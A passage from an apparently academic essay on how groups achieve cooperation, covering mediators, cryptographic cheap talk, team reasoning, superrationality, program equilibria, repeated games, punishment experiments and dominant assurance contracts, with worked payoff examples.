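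Forges and Ray also discuss a looser arrangement, in which players agree to follow the plan before they learn their own part. This doesn't help in the token game either, if the others carry on when somebody refuses. The refuser saves 0.6 for every token the plan would have made them give. (A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it, and responds when someone doesn't, can do more.)

### Plans that work only if they stay secret

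The neighbours can toss their coin in public, but some useful plans require secrecy. Suppose a job is worth 7 to both Mia and Tom if one of them works on it and 11 if both do, and working costs 5. This gives the payoffs that Aumann used for the game of chicken, with Mia's first:

| | Tom works | Tom rests |
|---|---|---|
| Mia works | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Mia rests | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two players have the highest combined payoff if both work, but each would then do better by resting. If a coin flip decides which one works, each gets 4.5 on average, slightly less than the 4.67 each averages in the symmetric equilibrium when they decide separately.

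A mediator can do better by drawing one of three cards, A, B or C, at random and telling Mia only whether it is A and Tom only whether it is C. Mia rests if the card is A, Tom rests if it is C, and each works otherwise. If Mia learns that the card is not A, it is equally likely to be B or C, so Tom is 50% likely to work. Working then gives her 4 on average and resting gives her 3.5, so she works. If the card is A, she knows that Tom will work, so she rests and gets 7. The same reasoning applies to Tom, and each averages 5.

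If both could see the card, the plan would fail on B, because each would rest, knowing that the other was about to work. Secrecy is useful here because the best outcome is not an equilibrium. In the gate example, one person going out already gives the highest possible total, so secrecy cannot raise it.

### Replacing the mediator with talk

People who need only a public lottery can run it themselves. In *Correlation through Language Games*, Blume (2025) describes a method in which two players each say "1" or "2" at the same moment. They play one equilibrium if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. If either player picks at random, both results are equally likely, whatever the other says. Ten households could each name a digit from 0 to 9, add them up and use the last digit of the total to pick the volunteer. The draw is fair if at least one household chooses at random.

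The players have to speak simultaneously, or the last speaker could choose the result. If they can't, one can write a number in a sealed envelope before the other speaks. Online, encryption can replace the envelope. This relies on one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that two players with limited computing power generally need one-way functions to create these lotteries by talking. They also report an earlier proof that these functions are sufficient.

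Secret recommendations are harder to create. When only two people talk, each hears everything the other says. Once they finish, Mia has no private information that helps her predict Tom's choice better than the conversation already does. Their choices must then form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so talking can give them only a lottery over Nash equilibria. In the job example, they can get at most 4.67 each if they share equally.

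Four or more players can carry out a joint plan through conversation alone. In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992), Bárány proved that they can choose a combination of actions with the right probabilities so that each learns only their own part. This works even if only two of them play the game, because the others help to hide information from those two. Blume explains that the method requires private conversations within parts of the group and some way to verify what people said earlier. It may also rely on threats that players would not want to carry out. Gerardi's later method needs neither verification nor such threats, but it requires at least five players.

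These results deal with one person cheating alone, but several members might conspire. In *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol*, Heller (2010) constructs a method that withstands any conspiracy of fewer than half the players, and shows that in general no method can withstand a conspiracy of half of them.

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, show how two players can manage without helpers. Mia and Tom could replace the three cards in this way:

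1. Mia lists the three pairs of instructions in random order, encrypts each instruction separately, and sends Tom the list. Only she can decrypt it.
2. Tom picks a pair at random. He scrambles the encrypted form of Mia's instruction without changing its content, so that she can't recognise which pair it came from, and sends it back.
3. Mia decrypts it and learns what she should do.
4. Mia reveals all three of Tom's instructions, in the order she sent them, and he reads the one he picked. He already knew that the list contained "work" twice and "rest" once, so this tells him nothing more about hers.

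Each also has to prove that they followed the rules, without revealing their secret choices.

Dodis and colleagues show that this kind of procedure can achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in a two-player game if the players have limited computing power, secure methods for this kind of joint calculation exist, and each player is ready to punish the other for cheating. Punishment matters because Mia could break off after learning her instruction but before Tom learns his. Tom would then hold her to the lowest payoff he can force on her.

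In the job example, Tom can punish Mia by resting. Her best response is to work, which gives her 2 and him 7, so his threat is credible. In other games, punishing the cheat would also hurt the punisher. Hubáček and colleagues prove that players can replace the mediator without empty threats only if every instruction leaves its recipient at least as well off as in their worst Nash equilibrium. They also find games in which some attractive plans fail this test.

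Imperfect understanding can also provide the secrecy. In Blume's example, a doctor and a lawyer run a public lottery to decide who gives way in a game of chicken, but each has a one-third chance of not understanding the other's jargon. Anyone who doesn't understand gives way. So sometimes both give way, which is the best outcome for the pair, and neither can tell when this will happen. Each gets an average payoff of about 3.7, compared with at most 3.5 if they share equally and always understand each other.

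### Rotas, traffic lights and assigned roles

Most everyday signals are public and need no cryptography. At a crossroads, a driver with a red light does best by stopping because the cross traffic has a green one, and a driver with a green light does best by going because the cross traffic will stop. A rota uses the date as its signal. If the two neighbours lock the gate on alternate nights, each averages 3.5, the same as with the coin.

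A rota can work even if households sometimes forget their turn. If ten households take turns and each forgets one time in ten, the gate stays open on 10% of nights, compared with 21% if they decide separately. An off-duty household still does best to leave the job to whoever's turn it is, as long as that household locks the gate at least 75% of the time. Below that, an off-duty household does better to lock the gate itself, and the rota is no longer an equilibrium.

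A visible difference between people can also serve as the shared signal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that in a game of chicken, even a tiny difference in payoffs may be enough for both players to expect the same one to give way. The household nearest the gate might therefore end up always locking it, which is efficient but not fair. Rotas and fixed roles also depend on the job being worth doing for whoever has to do it, which was not always true of the street party.

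### Naming exactly who must contribute

When a good needs several contributors, a group can agree in advance on who will contribute. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) describes experiments in which small groups received a sum of money if enough members each gave up a fixed amount. Groups that could talk worked out how many contributors they needed and named exactly that many people. They always obtained the good, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that couldn't talk had too few contributors 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded had too many, so fewer than a third had exactly the right number.

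Van de Kragt and colleagues call such a list a minimal contributing set. They think it works because each person on it is critical, meaning that the good fails if that person doesn't contribute. Suppose a good needs two contributors, and contributing costs each of them a fifth of the benefit. A named person who expects the other to contribute gets four fifths of the benefit by contributing and nothing by refusing. Everyone else gets the full benefit without contributing. In the symmetric equilibrium without talk, a group of ten facing these payoffs succeeds 79% of the time. It always succeeds if two people are named and both contribute.

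Contributing is not a dominant action, because it is wasted if another named person fails to contribute. The experiments also don't show how much of the success came from naming contributors, because groups that talked could exchange promises too, and talk raises contributions even when no one person's contribution is essential. However, van de Kragt and colleagues found that naming contributors made people feel less at risk and less torn about what they ought to do, which fits their explanation.

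They expected unreliable people to be a bigger problem in larger groups. If each named person has a 95% chance of contributing, a good that needs two contributors is provided 90% of the time, but one that needs 20 is provided only 36% of the time. Naming a 21st person as a spare would double the chance of providing the larger good to 72%. Each named person would still have a 38% chance of being decisive, so contributing would remain worthwhile if it cost a fifth of the benefit.

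## Reasoning as a team, as a copy or as a readable program

A joint plan works only if each member has reason to expect the others to do their parts. Some philosophers and game theorists argue that rational players can have such a reason without a signal, a promise or a penalty. The players might ask what the group should do instead of what each should do alone. They might be so alike that whatever one decides, the others decide too. Or they might leave their decisions to computer programs that can read one another's code. Each of these arguments can lead all the players to contribute in the four-player public goods dilemma, but they rest on quite different assumptions.

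### From "best for us" to "my part"

Team reasoning began as an answer to a simple game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that almost everyone in experiments chooses high. Yet standard game theory can't show that high is the rational choice. A player does best by matching what they expect the other to choose, but since the other player is in the same position, neither has anything to base an expectation on.

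Gold and Colman point out that a player can't justify choosing high by treating the other player's choice as a coin flip. On that assumption, high has an average payoff of 1 and low only 0.5. But if this reasoning were sound, the other player would use it too and would be certain to choose high, which contradicts the assumption.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the best-known theories of team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the basic inference roughly like this:

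1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member thinks of the group as a single agent with a single goal.
3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

Steps 2 to 4 have to be common knowledge in the group. The best combination is for both players to choose high in Hi-Lo, and for everyone to join in a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, each ordinary player can get only as far as "I should join if the others will". A team reasoner compares whole combinations and, because everyone joining is better than everyone staying out, concludes "I should join" without that condition.

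Van Damme and Carlsson objected that the usual argument for the better equilibrium comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group, an assumption that team reasoning makes explicitly.

The inference works only if one combination is better than all the others. The volunteer's dilemma has several equally good ones, each with a different volunteer, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do then. In the four-player token version, the players could all volunteer with whatever probability is best for the group when everyone uses it. That probability is 46%, and it would earn the group 80 tokens on average. This is more than the 64 that self-interested players average in the symmetric equilibrium but less than the 94 that a group gets by drawing lots, so even a perfect team would benefit from a shared signal.

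### When only some people think as a team

Bacharach thought that people reason as a team when a situation brings "we" to mind, not because they decide to. The same situation may or may not do this, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. When people play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money, typically 40% to 50% of them cooperate. Bacharach attributed this to some players seeing a problem "for us" and the rest seeing a problem "for me".

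In his theory, each member thinks as a team with probability ω. Those thinking as a team follow the plan with the highest expected payoff for the group, allowing for the members who won't follow it. In the four-player stag hunt, everyone gets 10 if all four join, anyone who stays out gets 3, and anyone who joins without all the others gets 0. Suppose that players who don't think as a team stay out to be safe, and that the group's payoff is the average of the four players' payoffs.

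If the team reasoners join, the hunt succeeds with probability ω⁴. On average, a share 1 − ω of the players stay out and get 3, so the group's payoff is

10ω⁴ + 3(1 − ω).

If the team reasoners all stay out, it is 3. If only some of them join, the hunt is certain to fail, so that plan is always worse than all staying out.

| Chance that each player thinks as a team (ω) | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
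|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four join | 6% | 13% | 24% | 41% | 66% |
| Group's payoff if team reasoners join | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Group's payoff if they stay out | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Joining is better when ω³ is above 0.3, so ω must be above about 67%. If ω is 80%, team reasoners join even though the hunt will probably fail.

An ordinary selfish player in this game also had to be 67% confident in each of the others. The two numbers match because players who don't think as a team get 3 either way, so the group gains only if the team reasoners gain. Team reasoning therefore doesn't make the hunt any less risky, but it spares players from having to predict what the others will do, which depends on what the others predict in turn. Team reasoners only have to judge how likely the others are to see the hunt as a joint problem. Bacharach assumed that all team reasoners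 know this probability, but it is not obvious how they would.

### Doing one's part when others may not

In the four-player public goods dilemma, a player who gives all ten tokens raises the group's total by 6, whatever the others do. If the group's goal is the highest total, a team reasoner should give even when certain that nobody else will, and would then end with 4 tokens while the others have 14 each. Bacharach's theory allows this outcome because a team reasoner cares about the team's payoff.

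Sugden rejects it. He argues that people reason as a team for mutual advantage, so they do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. Anyone can commit to reasoning this way, but the commitment requires nothing of them until they have assurance about the others. That assurance might come from public commitments, or from long experience of a practice such as giving directions to strangers.

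Sugden's version fits the conditional cooperators in Zurich better, since a team reasoner who wanted the highest total would have offered all 20 tokens whatever the others gave. But if players need assurance before they act, much of it has to come from something other than team reasoning. Gold and Colman also note that in Sugden's more recent work, any convention qualifies if it makes everyone better off than they could guarantee on their own. That would include both players choosing low in Hi-Lo, so the newer version no longer explains why people choose high.

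### Objections to team reasoning

One objection is that nothing makes it rational to take the group's view. Gold and Colman largely accept this. Instrumental reasoning finds the best means to an agent's ends, so it can't determine whether thinking as "I" or as "we" is better until it is settled whose ends count. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that individuals can see that the group can bring about outcomes they prefer. But in a public goods dilemma, selfish individuals would prefer even more that everyone else thought as a team while they did not. A moral theory could require people to take the group's view, but the requirement to cooperate would then come from morality rather than rationality.

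Gold and Colman reply that standard theory also assumes who the agent is. People make each choice at a particular moment, and what they want then can conflict with what is best for them over a lifetime. Most of us still treat the whole person as the agent, but instrumental reasoning doesn't justify this any more than it justifies treating the group as the agent. Team reasoning shows that joining is rational for someone who identifies with the group. Whether people identify with it is a question for psychology, and discussion is one possible source of that identification.

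The economist Ken Binmore objects instead that a player's payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about, so someone who cooperates can't really have had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, team reasoning is just another name for caring about other people. Gold (2014) replies in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that the payoffs show what players want when they see themselves as separate agents, and that they may want something else as members of a team.

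In the four-player public goods dilemma, anyone who cares about the group's total will give all ten tokens, with or without team reasoning. Team reasoning can make a difference in the stag hunt. Suppose the four hunters care only about the group's total, but each still decides as an individual. If the other three stay out, a hunter who joins alone reduces the total from 12 to 9, so it is best to stay out too, and everyone staying out is still an equilibrium.

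Some prisoner's dilemmas work the same way. In an example from Gold and Sugden, two players get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 10. If both players care only about their average payoff, each values that last outcome at 5. Cooperating is then best if the other player cooperates, but defecting is still best if the other defects.

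Inventing different preferences for the hunters can always remove the problem, but it also changes the game. If each hunter valued everyone joining at 1 and every other outcome at 0, joining could never make a hunter worse off. Playing safe would then have no advantage, so the hunters would not be playing a stag hunt. Inventing preferences in a similar way could also "explain" any behaviour.

It is much harder to show that people reason as a team. As Gold points out, someone who cooperates may be reasoning as a team or may simply expect the others to cooperate, so behaviour in an ordinary stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma can't show which.

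### Playing against copies

Another argument for cooperation applies even to players who care only about themselves. Suppose the four players in the public goods dilemma are exact copies of one another, so they will all reason in the same way. Then either all will give or all will keep. Each gets 16 if all give and 10 if all keep, so each should give.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a more general version called superrationality. According to the definition quoted in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), superrational thinkers take into account that the others in their group are superrational too. If everyone faces the same choice and there is one right answer, they will all find it, so each only has to ask which answer would be best if everyone chose it. The definition applies only to symmetric games, in which every player is in the same position.

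In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you see an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box nearly always get the million. But the contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the closed one alone.

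The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how to turn this into a two-player game. Each player may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if the *other* player leaves the $1,000. Taking it earns a player $1,000 more whatever the other does, yet both are far better off if both leave it than if both take it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the players think alike, each one's choice is also a fairly reliable prediction of the other's.

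### Evidence and causes

Causal decision theorists say that people should judge an action by what it causes. Your decision does not affect a copy's, so in the public goods dilemma you get 6 tokens more by keeping your tokens, whatever the copies do. Noticing that you are about to keep them is bad news, because it suggests that the copies will do the same. But if you give your tokens just to avoid this bad news, you do not change what the copies do.

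Evidential decision theorists say that people should judge an action by what they can expect if they take it. A player grouped with three copies can expect 16 from giving and 10 from keeping. They add that people who reason this way do better when they meet each other. A causal decision theorist can reply that those people had more generous partners, and that any one of them would have got 22 by keeping. Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists reject evidential reasoning, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both views still have committed supporters.

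Binmore argues that the appeal to symmetry changes the game. If two players can't choose differently, the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects are impossible, and the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If they can choose differently, rational players may still make the same choice, but it doesn't follow that one would have switched if the other had. They also can't use symmetry to decide which choice to make, since everyone keeping is as symmetrical as everyone giving.

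Evidential reasoners can answer that they need only claim that their own choice is good evidence of what the other player will do, which is weaker than claiming that the other player would switch. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) offers another response. It extends superrationality to asymmetric games by assuming that the players would have known each other's strategies whatever they had chosen. Anyone who accepts this can answer Binmore, but that is a very strong assumption to make about people.

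### How alike the players must be

A forum post, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that your replica can differ from you in ways such as hair colour, as long as it decides about prisoner's dilemmas exactly as you do. For an evidential reasoner, even that match can be imperfect.

Suppose each of the other three players makes the same choice as you with probability *r*. You can then expect 3*r* of them to give if you give, and 3(1 − *r*) if you keep. Each giver is worth 4 tokens to you, and giving costs you 6, so giving has the higher expected payoff if

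4 × 3 × (2*r* − 1) > 6,

which means if *r* is above 75%. The threshold depends on how much the players can do for one another. In the game with $1,000 and $1 million, it is only 50.05%, because each player gives up so little compared with what the other gains. In the German experiments with 100 players and a return of 0.04 per token, it would be 62%.

These numbers are harder to reach than they may look, because similarity counts only if your own choice gives you new evidence about what the others will do. If you already know that 60% of people like you give, you should expect about 60% of the other players to give, whether or not you do. The similarity between strangers who share a background may therefore give an evidential reasoner no reason to cooperate.

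Many people expect others to act as they do, which psychologists call social projection. This may explain some cooperation without making it rational. Real twins cooperate more often than strangers in a prisoner's dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no suggestion that they do so because of this argument.

### Programs that read one another

Now suppose each player writes a computer program that will choose for them, and every program can read the others before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004, building on an idea that van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace to a 1988 article by Howard. In the public goods dilemma, each player could submit this program:

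*If the other three programs are identical to this one, give all ten tokens. Otherwise, keep them.*

If all four submit it, each program finds three copies of itself and gives, so each player gets 16. If one player submits anything else, the other three programs keep their tokens and that player gets at most 10, so no player gains by changing programs alone. The programs can't get stuck trying to predict one another, because they only compare texts. Each program needs its own text for the comparison, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that the players can either give the program access to its text or write it so that it can reproduce itself.

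Tennenholtz called such a result a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes clear that this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which players choose programs instead of actions. Keeping is dominant in the original game because the others' choices don't depend on yours, but in the larger game their programs' choices depend on which program you submit. A selfish causal decision theorist can therefore submit the program too, since submitting a different one would cause the other programs to keep their tokens.

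This works only if each player's program is the one the others read, and the player can't replace or overrule it afterwards. A player who could display the cooperative program but secretly run "always keep" would get 22.

Everyone submitting "always keep" is still an equilibrium, because changing one program doesn't make the others give. But a player who submits the cooperative program against three that always keep loses nothing, unlike a player who gives alone in the original game, because the cooperative program keeps its tokens too.

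Disagreement about which programs to submit may be a bigger problem. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could jointly achieve and that give each of them at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. In the four-player game, one such equilibrium has three players give and one keep, so the givers get 12 each and the free-rider gets 22. No one gains by departing from this plan because the other programs would then keep all their tokens. Everyone prefers the plan to the 10 they would each get if all four kept their tokens, though the givers would prefer an equal split.

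### Programs that allow for differences

The program that looks for exact copies is fragile. If one player adds a comment or a blank line, which has no effect on what the program does, all four programs keep their tokens.

*Proof-based programs* look at what another program will do, not at how its author wrote it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this approach using mathematical logic. Suppose Susan and Roberto leave their joint project to programs. Each program searches for a proof that the other will work hard. It works hard if it finds one and slacks off otherwise. It might seem that neither proof can get started without the other, but a result called Löb's theorem solves the problem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

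1. Take the statement "both programs will work hard".
2. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof, given enough time, and would work hard. The statement would then be true.
3. The system can prove step 2 by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both programs find this proof and work hard.

The two programs can have different source code. Neither will work hard for a program that always slacks off, as long as the proof system can't prove anything false.

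*Simulation-based programs* run the other player's program. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that is much easier to build than a proof-based program. With a small probability, say 1%, it works hard without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice. If Susan and Roberto both use it, her program runs his, which runs hers, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain by working hard, so the chain lasts about 100 runs on average. Each program in the chain then copies that choice, so Susan and Roberto both work hard.

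Susan and Roberto each get 7 this way. If Roberto instead submitted a program that always slacks off, he would get 8 in 1% of cases and 6 in the rest, an average of 6.02, so he does better with the cooperative program.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this method also works with programs that are hard to interpret, but that it may never finish when there are more than two players. In a group of four, each program would run three others, and each of those would run three more. They solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that every chain of simulations can stop at the same point.

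*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) observes that the exact-copy program relies on the players being similar, while approaches that use proofs or simulations do not. Those approaches are closer to an offer to cooperate if the other side does too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* likewise describes Tennenholtz's program equilibrium as a conditional arrangement, like legal contracts and sellers' promises to match competitors' prices. People usually can't let others read how they will decide, but *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* gives smart contracts as an existing case that comes close. These are programs on a blockchain that can inspect one another's code.

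## Repetition, contracts and other ways to enforce a joint plan

A program equilibrium works because a player who abandons the plan changes what the other players do. People who can't show each other how they will decide may get a similar effect by meeting again. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling with noticing in 1956 that people often keep agreements only because they would lose more valuable agreements later if they cheated now.

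### How much future a threat needs

Suppose the four players in the public goods dilemma play repeatedly. After each round, everyone sees what each player gave, and another round follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The players adopt a plan to give all ten tokens each round until someone gives less, and to keep all their tokens in every round after that.

A player who keeps the tokens in some round gets 22 instead of 16, a gain of 6. In every later round that player gets 10 instead of 16, a loss of 6. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Giving is therefore worthwhile if

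6 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6,

which means if δ is at least 0.5. At that value, the players can expect one more round on average. The threat is credible, because once the others keep their tokens for good, each player does best to keep them too.

With *n* players and a return of *m* per token, the same calculation gives

δ ≥ (1 − *m*)/(*mn* − *m*).

If the banker's multiplier stays at 1.6, a group of 100 needs a continuation probability of at least 0.62, slightly more than the 0.5 that four players need. Mistakes are a bigger problem for large groups. If each player accidentally keeps the tokens in 1% of rounds, four players go about 25 rounds on average before the first slip ends their cooperation, but 100 players usually have a slip in the first or second round. A group can forgive slips by keeping for a few rounds and then starting again. With four players, two rounds of keeping deter cheating if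 the continuation probability is at least 0.62, and three rounds do so if it is at least 0.54.

All of this fails if selfish players know which round is the last. They have no reason to follow the plan in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the ten-round token game. A game that continues after each round with probability 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average, but no round is certain to be the last, so players who break the plan always risk losing future gains.

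Repetition makes giving possible but not certain. If the other three will keep their tokens whatever happens, a player who gives loses 6 and gains nothing later, so it is still an equilibrium for everyone to always keep. Unfair plans can be equilibria too. Three players could give in every round while the fourth always keeps, so that each giver earns 12 per round and the free-rider earns 22. A giver who stops gains 6 once and then loses 2 per round, so this plan holds if δ is at least 0.75. The general result, called the folk theorem, is roughly that if the players are likely enough to continue, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold them down to, which is 10 in this game.

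### What talk adds, and what it can undo

Talk doesn't change the continuation probability, δ, required for cooperation. If δ is 0.3, promises to give don't help selfish players. If δ is 0.8, they have many equilibria to choose from, and talk can help them settle on one.

Talking can also help when players can't see for certain who gave. Suppose the four players, Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora, each get only a private impression of whether each of the others gave, and each impression has a 10% chance of being wrong. If Ana thinks Ben cheated and responds by keeping her own tokens, Carl and Dora may think she is the one cheating. If Ana, Carl and Dora instead compare their impressions of Ben and go with the majority, they misjudge him only 2.8% of the time, assuming they report honestly and their errors are independent.

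Honesty is hard to ensure, though. If the group stops giving in response to cheating, Ana loses too, so she would rather say she saw nothing. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) give conditions under which public reports can still sustain cooperation. The players have to be patient, and their observations have to be informative enough. A central idea is to judge each player by the others' reports and design the punishment so that no one's report affects their own later payoff, which leaves Ana with nothing to gain by lying.

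However, talk can weaken a threat. Suppose Ben keeps his tokens once and then proposes that everyone start giving again. All four would get 16 instead of 10, so they all prefer to forgive him. But if Ben can predict this, he gains 6 by cheating and loses nothing later.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask which plans survive this temptation. In their weaker test, a plan fails if the players can reach a point where they would all rather switch to another part of the same plan. A plan in which players revert permanently to keeping fails this test, because they would all rather go back to giving.

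Some plans pass this test. In Susan and Roberto's joint project, each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack off. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. They could agree that anyone who slacks off must then work hard for one round while the other slacks off. If Roberto cheats, Susan gets 8 instead of 7 in the next round, so she has no reason to let him off. Roberto gains 1 by cheating but loses 2 in the next round. If he refuses to make amends, he gets 6 instead of 5 in that round but still has to work alone in the next. Neither cheating nor refusing benefits him if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for permanent reversion.

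Rewarding the punishers is harder in the four-player game. If Ben gives his tokens while the other three keep theirs, they get 14 each, which is less than the 16 each they would get by forgiving him. Together, the three can never get more than the 48 they get when everyone gives. They therefore can't all gain from punishing Ben, though one of them could gain at the others' expense and so have a reason to block forgiveness.

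The danger may be smaller in practice than in theory. Groups in Ostrom's experiments that could talk before every round had repeated chances to forgive each other, yet they earned far more than groups that couldn't talk.

### Who pays for punishment

When a group stops contributing in response to a free-rider, innocent members suffer too. A fine can target the free-rider alone, but someone has to give something up to impose it.

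*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested whether people would do so. In the experiment, 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens per round and the same return as in the token game, *m* = 0.4. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew in advance how long each part would last. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had given and could then assign each of them up to ten points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings in that round. Assigning one point cost 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

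If all the players are selfish and know this about each other, punishment should make no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so giving would unravel just as it does without punishment. The actual contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Average of all rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |
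| New group each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group each round, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Players in these groups could not build a reputation, because the screen listed the others' contributions in a random order each time.

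Free-riders lost much of their earnings to punishment. In groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. Someone who gives nothing while the others give everything earns 44 tokens before punishment. Receiving 6.8 points would reduce that to about 14, compared with the 32 they would earn by giving everything too.

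Groups that stayed together also earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round, and the reshuffled groups did not earn more with it until the last two rounds. By the last round, earnings with punishment were about 20% higher in the stable groups and 10% higher in the others. A group with only a few rounds to play might therefore lose by allowing fines. Some players also punished people who had given more than average. Reasons given in a questionnaire after the experiment included revenge and the wish to earn more than the others.

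Members who want a free rider punished may still prefer that someone else bear the burden of doing it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes people who leave this burden to others as second-order free riders. A player who always gives but never punishes is an example.

A group that plays repeatedly can address this by making punishment part of the plan. In the ten-token game, the four players could use Fehr and Gächter's points. If one player keeps the tokens, the other three each pay 2 to assign two points, which cuts the free-rider's 22 tokens to 8.8. If anyone fails to punish, everyone stops giving for good. A player who skips the punishment saves 2 now but loses 6 in each later round, so punishing is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.25. Fines can halve the continuation probability the group needs, and nobody pays them as long as everyone follows the plan.

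However, the members must be able to see who punished. Fehr and Gächter's players could not see this, and they knew when the game would end, so this kind of threat can't explain why they punished. Many of them were evidently willing to pay just to punish free-riders.

Excluding people may be another way to punish them. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) in which players can ostracise those who don't cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, even selfish players can then cooperate in every round but the last.

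### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

People who will meet only once need some other way to bind themselves. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. If the dike is built, it is worth 900 to someone who helped and 950 to someone who left the work to others. Someone who helps with a dike that turns out too low loses 100. The townspeople therefore have reason to hold back, both because their work may be wasted and because they would rather free-ride.

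Under an assurance contract, pledges bind people only if enough of them sign, which removes the risk of wasted work. If the contract requires everyone's signature, it also prevents free-riding, because nobody can have the dike without signing.

In the four-player game, such a contract would release everyone from their pledges unless all four signed. A player who signs gets 16 if the others sign too and 10 otherwise, so signing can't lead to a loss. But if the others all refuse, one signature changes nothing, so everyone refusing is still an equilibrium. If signing takes even a little effort, a player who expects the others to refuse strictly prefers not to sign. Requiring all four signatures also means that the town can flood because one person forgot to sign. If the contract needs only three signatures, the signers get 12 each and the fourth player gets 22, so each player hopes to be the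 one left out.

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus for people who sign a contract that then fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) illustrates this with a project worth $100 to each person, for which each signer pays $80. Suppose there are ten people, the project costs $800, and all ten must sign. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays $5 to each person who signed. Each person's gain is then:

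| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $20 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is now a dominant action, so everyone signs, the project goes ahead, and the organiser never pays the bonus. The pessimistic equilibrium has disappeared, because anyone who expects the contract to fail wants to sign and collect $5.

The organiser could also charge just under $100 and keep almost the whole gain, since people would still rather pay than lose the project. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards $80.

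This works well only if the organiser knows roughly what the project is worth to people. If one of the ten values it at only $70, she won't sign when the others do, because she would lose $10. The contract then fails and the organiser owes the other nine $45. The organiser could require fewer signatures, but then people could again hope to benefit without paying.

Tabarrok also analyses a large group whose members' valuations of the good are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The organiser makes the most profit by requiring about half the members to sign, and the contract then succeeds only about half the time. This holds even if the good costs nothing to produce, in which case the group should always have it. A forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues for similar reasons that such contracts will rarely raise much money, since it is hard to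 find many people who all value a good above some minimum. But the basic idea has some experimental support. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) found that these contracts increased the provision of public goods.

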